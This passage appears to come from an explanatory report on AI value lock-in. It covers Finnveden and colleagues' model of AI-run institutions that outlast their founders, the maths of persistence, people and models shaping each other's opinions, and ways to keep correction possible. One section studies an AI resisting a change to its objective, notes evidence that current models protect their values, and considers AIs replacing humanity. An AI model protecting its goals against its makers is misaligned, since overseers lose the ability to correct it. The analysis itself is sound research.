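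Examining a model's internal activity could also help reveal its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple programs to predict a model's utilities from this activity, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. This suggests that large models represent something like a ranking of outcomes. But the team trained the programs on the models' stated choices, so they would be poor at revealing an objective that a model kept out of its answers. Researchers would need to check the internal ranking against behaviour that the model had no reason to fake.

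The most relevant tests would give AI agents realistic opportunities to gain something by harming people, with no sign that anyone was watching. Researchers could repeat these tests as models became more capable and had more options. If models kept protecting people even when they had to give up a lot to do so, that would be much stronger evidence than their answers to a questionnaire. But researchers can't safely give an AI a real opportunity to replace humanity, and an AI capable of replacing humanity might recognise a fake opportunity.

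## How values become locked in

An AI's preferences about humanity matter far more if it will still have them in a million years. People who dislike a government can usually expect it to fall or change its policies within a few generations. A superintelligence might never lose power or change its goals, so whichever civilisation it kept or created could last for as long as there was energy to run it.

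*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) explains how values could become locked in. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, so its argument doesn't require superintelligence. By the paper's definition, values become locked in when powerful actors who might have adopted many different values will almost certainly keep to a much smaller set from then on. A locked-in society could still hold elections, build cities and settle other stars, as long as its rulers' values stayed within that set.

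### How an institution could outlast its founders

Foreign armies, ageing leaders, disloyal supporters and new technologies have all brought governments down. Defeat in war ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could remove each of these sources of change, for instance under a world government whose rulers want to preserve their constitution for ever.

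Rulers who wanted to lock in a set of values would begin by storing it in far more detail than a written document allows. An AI could question a constitution's founders about thousands of borderline cases and later answer on their behalf, whereas nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of gene editing. The rulers could store the whole AI, or even emulations of the founders' brains.

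They would then protect the stored mind from damage. Suppose each copy of a stored bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping between checks. If the computer keeps three copies and takes the majority value, the result is wrong only if at least two copies flip, which has a probability of about three in a million. With 21 copies, at least 11 have to flip, and the probability falls to about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸. A mind stored in a trillion bits could go through a million yearly checks with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of any error. This assumes the copies fail independently, but an earthquake can destroy a whole data centre, so the rulers would also spread copies around the world.

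AIs loyal to the constitution would do all the essential work, including that of judges, soldiers and engineers. When a new dilemma arose, the rulers could restart the original mind, tell it what it needed to know and ask for a ruling. They could also give several copies of it the same facts in different orders and see whether they agreed. An AI that works on hard problems for years has to learn, and learning might change its values. The rulers could therefore reset it often and have less experienced copies approve its proposals. If some argument kept changing AIs' minds, the rulers could stop AIs from hearing it, or even ban philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues accept that institutions allowing ambitious philosophy might all arrive at similar values, as some moral realists would expect. In that case, only institutions that refused to think about certain questions could preserve whatever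 values they liked.

Finally, the rulers would have to stop anyone else from becoming strong enough to overturn the constitution. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent as much computing power as a human brain has. Using that much to watch each of eight billion people day and night would cost $700 trillion a year, around six times what the world produces. If the price fell a hundredfold, which might happen within a decade or two if past trends continue, the cost would be about 6% of world output. The rulers might not need to watch everyone so closely. It could be enough to keep people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power, or leaving for parts of space outside the government's control.

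An institution that had no use for people could go further and replace the whole population with loyal AIs, so that nobody was left to rebel. Finnveden and colleagues think this would go far beyond what stability requires. An AI that wants to stay in control therefore has a strong reason to restrict people but a much weaker one to kill them. Soares, however, expects that killing them would be easier than guarding them forever. People restricted this way would have something like a protected Earth, but not full self-government.

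### The arithmetic of persistence

If a set of values has the same chance r of changing every year, the chance that it lasts T years is

(1 − r)ᵀ.

For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the annual chance of failure, r, must satisfy (1 − r)^1,000,000 = 0.9, which gives r ≈ 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in ten million.

| Yearly chance of change | Chance of lasting a thousand years | Chance of lasting a million years |
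|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 23,000 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | Practically zero |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in ten million | 99.99% | 90% |

No human institution has come close to the last row. Natural disasters alone would be too frequent for a civilisation as fragile as ours to last that long. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that the natural risk of human extinction or permanent collapse is about one in 10,000 this century, or one in a million a year. At that rate, a civilisation has only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. But asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions threaten humanity mainly by filling the sky with dust, which kills crops that AIs running on nuclear power would not need.

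The yearly chance of change doesn't have to start so low. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years can use them to make itself secure for another 20, then use those to prepare for another 40, and so on. Suppose its chance of losing power is 10% in the first period and 5% in the second, and keeps halving in each later period. Its chance of never losing power is then about 81%. If the risk stayed at 10% per period, the government would have only a 17% chance of surviving the 17 periods needed to pass a million years.

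Lock-in could also become likely simply because there is so much time for it to happen. If the world had a 0.1% chance each year of entering a state it would never leave, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years.

### Why an AI might protect its objective

An AI might try to preserve its objective even if nobody told it to. Suppose the sand counter expects to count a billion grains a year for ten years, and its makers propose switching it to shells after the first year. It judges both futures by its current objective, so it refuses, because it would count only one billion grains instead of ten billion if it agreed. Bostrom and others infer that an agent with almost any goal has an instrumental reason to protect that goal, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if it keeps pursuing it.

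Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that this follows from rationality alone. In an example adapted from theirs, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. If she spends that day painting and doesn't press it, she is pursuing her goal while she has it. The next day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she can stop painting without failing at anything she wants. On their view, she doesn't act irrationally at any time.

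A critic in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replies that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button. At that point she still wants the wall to be blue, and she knowingly does something that will leave it unfinished. This reply seems right for any agent that, like the sand counter, scores its whole future by its present objective. If V₀ is that objective and sₜ is the state of the world in year t, the agent is trying to maximise

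V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

Another kind of agent might score each year by whatever objective it had that year, so it would want to switch to an objective that was very easy to satisfy. Whether a superintelligence protects its values therefore depends on which kind of agent its makers build. One of the paper's authors accepts in the same discussion that AIs might protect their goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality, for example because they had come to care about those goals as Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. There is some evidence that current AI models sometimes act to keep their values.

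An AI that normally protected its objective could still have a reason to give it up. For example, if people were about to switch off every paperclip maximiser they found, such an AI might get more paperclips made by adopting a different objective.

### MacAskill's routes to lasting effects

MacAskill thinks our actions now could still make a difference in a million years even if they neither cause nor prevent extinction, though many people assume otherwise. He looks for events that could easily have gone another way, would have effects that last for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, and would predictably make the future better or worse.

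Some of the routes MacAskill describes would give rulers more control over what comes after them. Rulers could set up AI-run institutions like the one Finnveden and colleagues describe, or they could live indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the army, the police and the Politburo with versions of himself. Rulers could also design their successors. A future dictator might not need secret police, because he could design every citizen to adore him. People could also redesign themselves. A religious zealot might edit his own brain so that no evidence could shake his faith.

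Values could also become locked in if the shocks that used to bring rulers down stopped happening. Once people or AIs had invented every important technology, no new one could upset the balance of power. If a single government ruled the world, it would have no foreign enemies. If there were several powers but attacking was much harder than defending, none could conquer the others, and their original borders might last forever. This could happen in space if star systems are easy to defend. If governments auctioned off the stars, whoever was richest at the time might then keep most of the galaxy permanently.

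MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of the fall will come from something other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. The estimate is his own judgement, based partly on forecasts that AGI will probably arrive this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose it is now 9, so the standard deviation is 3. If events this century reduce the variance to 6, the standard deviation will be about 2.45, and the range of likely futures will be only about 18% narrower.

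MacAskill also argues that if an AI killed everyone, the universe probably wouldn't stay empty, because the AI would go on to build its own civilisation. Someone who thinks this would be bad in the long run has to think the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. He suspects that most of his readers do think so, but this is a judgement about which values would govern the future, and preventing extinction doesn't remove the need to make it.

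### When people and models learn from each other

People's values could also become locked in without anybody planning it. AI models learn opinions from people, and people pick up opinions from AI models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) asks whether this loop could leave a whole population with false beliefs that new evidence hardly changes.

In their mathematical model, everyone tries to estimate the same unknown number. Each person makes imperfect measurements, tells an AI what they conclude, and hears back the AI's summary of everybody's conclusions. People treat the summary as independent evidence although it includes their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. Let n be the number of people, a the weight the AI gives to each person's opinion, and b the weight each person gives to the AI's. Every trip round the loop multiplies the confidence already in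 it by

n × a × b.

The group eventually finds the right answer if the product is below 1, but becomes ever more certain of a wrong one if it is above 1. With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21 (100 × 0.11 × 0.11). Confidence that came from the first few measurements then grows about 14,000-fold in 50 trips, while each new measurement adds only a little, so the group never corrects its early errors. Small weights are enough to push the product above 1, though people may give less weight to an opinion as the group behind it gets larger. People can also check facts for themselves, which the model leaves out.

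Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. The copies played people with opinions on four questions from an online debating forum, such as whether a falling population would benefit future generations. Another copy played an expert that had no knowledge of its own and only summarised what the others believed. Opinions on all four questions converged near one extreme. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the expert, so the experiment is better evidence of how lock-in might work than of how readily real people would defer to an AI.

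They also looked for the loop in about 838,000 real conversations, held over a year between some 167,000 people and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. They sorted the concepts that users mentioned into a tree of topics and scored diversity by how distantly related two randomly chosen concepts were, from 0 (all identical) to 1 (all unrelated). The diversity of concepts about morality, politics or religion fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.

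The results were more consistent when OpenAI's models changed. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned abruptly downwards at each of the three updates that Qiu and colleagues could study. Among the most active 1% of users, updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers don't know why the drops occurred, and call their evidence preliminary. Someone who asks a chatbot about fewer moral topics may not have changed any moral beliefs, and opinions can become less varied while remaining open to change.

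An assistant that learned from only one person could slow change too. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose personal AIs learn their values and then reinforce them. Circumstances keep changing, and at any moment some set of values suits them best. If the best values move a distance v in each period, a user's own values trail behind them by

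v × (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w),

where α is the assistant's influence, λ is how fast it updates its picture of the user, and w is how fast the user learns from experience. If w is 0.05 and λ is 0.1, a user whose assistant has no influence is 20 periods behind. With α at 0.5, the same user is 120 periods behind. An assistant that updated five times as fast would cut this to 40.

Tomašev and colleagues tested this with simulated people. In their model, they also assumed that values are better when they fit the circumstances, but people don't always judge values that way. If a country began persecuting a minority, someone whose AI assistant kept them as tolerant as before would count as badly adapted in this model. They acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes a moral duty. An AI that slowed every change in people's values would delay both reforms and moral disasters.

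### Doubts about permanent values

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson says he thinks people exaggerate how stable AI would make anyone's values. He points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but its makers keep altering it, and it tends to stop working well over time. Immortality wouldn't let anyone take over the world either, since many immortal beings could go on competing with one another. Hanson thinks MacAskill's argument requires a single AI to pull far ahead of everyone else very suddenly, which he has long considered unlikely. Even if one did, he expects it to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

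The comparison with firms is weaker than it looks, because a firm changes partly as new people join it with aims of their own, whereas the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would consist of AIs that it could copy, test and reset. Meeting aliens in a billion years would also not help anyone living under a bad regime before then.

Hanson's doubts about AI values are harder to answer. Lock-in would be easiest if an AI kept its objective separate from the rest of its knowledge, so that learning never changed the objective. Hanson sees many reasons to doubt that AIs will be like this. Finnveden and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that learning could change an AI's values, because human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions that experience can alter. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate value drift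 from within, but they have no argument that rules out every source of it.

One safeguard they suggest is to have many AIs judge each case and follow the majority. This works very well against random errors. If each of 101 AIs independently has a 10% chance of misjudging a case, the chance that a majority misjudges it is less than 1 in 10²³. But voting doesn't correct errors that all the AIs share. For example, there might be a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that somebody would think of an argument that changed every AI's mind. The institution's values would then have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years, however many AIs voted.

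Values that an AI learned in training might also lead to unexpected behaviour later. Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) summarises Yudkowsky and Soares as arguing that people who know how training shaped a mind still know little about what it will want in other circumstances. If they are right, rulers could test an AI thoroughly on Earth and still be wrong about what it would do around another star in ten thousand years. This would make deliberate lock-in harder without making people safer, because an AI that had protected humanity for centuries could still drift into replacing it.

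### Fixing a mistake or freezing an injustice

Suppose an AI concludes that digital minds are conscious, replaces humanity with them, and is wrong. If someone had a 1% chance each year of discovering this and changing the AI's plans, the error would last about a century on average. If the AI had locked in its theory of consciousness, so that the yearly chance was one in ten million, the error would last ten million years on average.

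An AI that kept human civilisation exactly as it was could also do lasting harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that AI could perpetuate the moral defects of the present, including some that nobody has noticed yet. If an AI had preserved the Roman Empire as it was in the year 100, it would have made slavery permanent, because no slave revolt could have succeeded and no reformer could have changed the law.

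If an AI had kept an injustice in place, a later reform could still help the victims or their descendants, but it could not help people the AI had killed. As in Turchin's argument from option value, an AI that was unsure of its values would therefore have a reason to keep people alive, but no equally good reason to keep their institutions as they are.

Some things may be worth locking in. Finnveden and colleagues mention basic human rights. A rule against killing people to replace them may be another, since it would offer little protection if the AI could repeal it. They also suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those made through a few processes that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. The rule against killing would then be permanent, while people could still amend nearly everything else.

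Voting corrects mistakes only if voters can come to disagree with their rulers. If an AI could design the next generation to admire it, as MacAskill fears, elections could continue indefinitely without changing anything. A constitution meant to keep correction possible would therefore have to limit how anyone shapes the beliefs of new people, and how far an AI may influence those already alive.

### Three ways to keep correction possible

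MacAskill's preferred safeguard is a long reflection, which he describes in a passage that Hanson quotes. People in a stable world, safe from catastrophe, would spend many centuries working out what a better society would be like before taking irreversible steps, such as spreading across the stars. Even a thousand-year delay would lose only a tiny part of the reachable universe.

Someone would have to prevent others from taking irreversible steps during the reflection. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because people would need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates the danger, because an authority strong enough to stop anyone from settling space could also refuse to give up power afterwards. Hanson also doubts that careful deliberation has driven much moral change so far. If he is right, centuries of debate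 might produce less progress than MacAskill hopes, though it could still prevent a hasty mistake.

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should instead work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and act only where those wishes agree. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. The AI could finish this work in days, whereas a long reflection might take centuries, and nobody would have to choose today which moral theory to build in. Yudkowsky intended the proposal as a starting point that could replace itself if people would want that.

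People who haven't done the reflecting can't easily check the result, which might also depend on how people learn and argue. Suppose the AI simulates a thousand ways this could happen, and people decide to remain human in 600 of them and to become digital minds in the other 400. There is then no coherent wish for the AI to act on, and it should leave the matter alone. If it had run only one simulation, it would have seen a clear answer. The AI would also need to know whose wishes to extrapolate. If it included only humans, it might ignore conscious machines, but if it included every digital mind, whoever made the most copies could decide the outcome.

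The remaining possibility is to divide power, so that no single AI or government can impose its mistakes on everyone. MacAskill thinks moral progress often depends on having to answer opponents, which a dictator can avoid. If ten independent societies each had a 20% chance of wrongly replacing their own people, the chance that humanity would disappear from all ten would be about one in ten million, but the chance that it would disappear from at least one would be 89%.

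Divided power might not last, and it might not keep values open if it did. MacAskill worries that in an unregulated contest, the ideologies that produced the greatest military power would suppress all the others. Hanson agrees that competition may eventually make everyone's values converge, but guesses that they would converge much faster under a central authority that tried to regulate the competition. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could also let a country make promises it could never take back, such as a promise to retaliate against an attack even if doing so hurt the country itself. Such a promise might deter a war, but the country would be stuck with it if it turned out to be a mistake.

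| Approach | Who could correct a mistake | What has to stay fixed | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | People who win the argument | A ban on irreversible steps | The authority that enforces the ban never gives up power |
| Extrapolated volition | The AI, if it predicts people's considered wishes correctly | The method of prediction, at least to begin with | Nobody can check the prediction |
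| Divided power | Societies that made a different choice | Limits on conquest | The strongest values win, whether or not they are good |

The three approaches would treat a plan to replace humanity differently. During a long reflection, the plan would be forbidden, however good the arguments for it seemed. An AI that followed humanity's extrapolated volition would carry out the plan if people would eventually have agreed on it, even if it horrified nearly everyone alive today. Under divided power, a society could replace its own members, and people elsewhere could see what became of the successors before deciding whether to follow.
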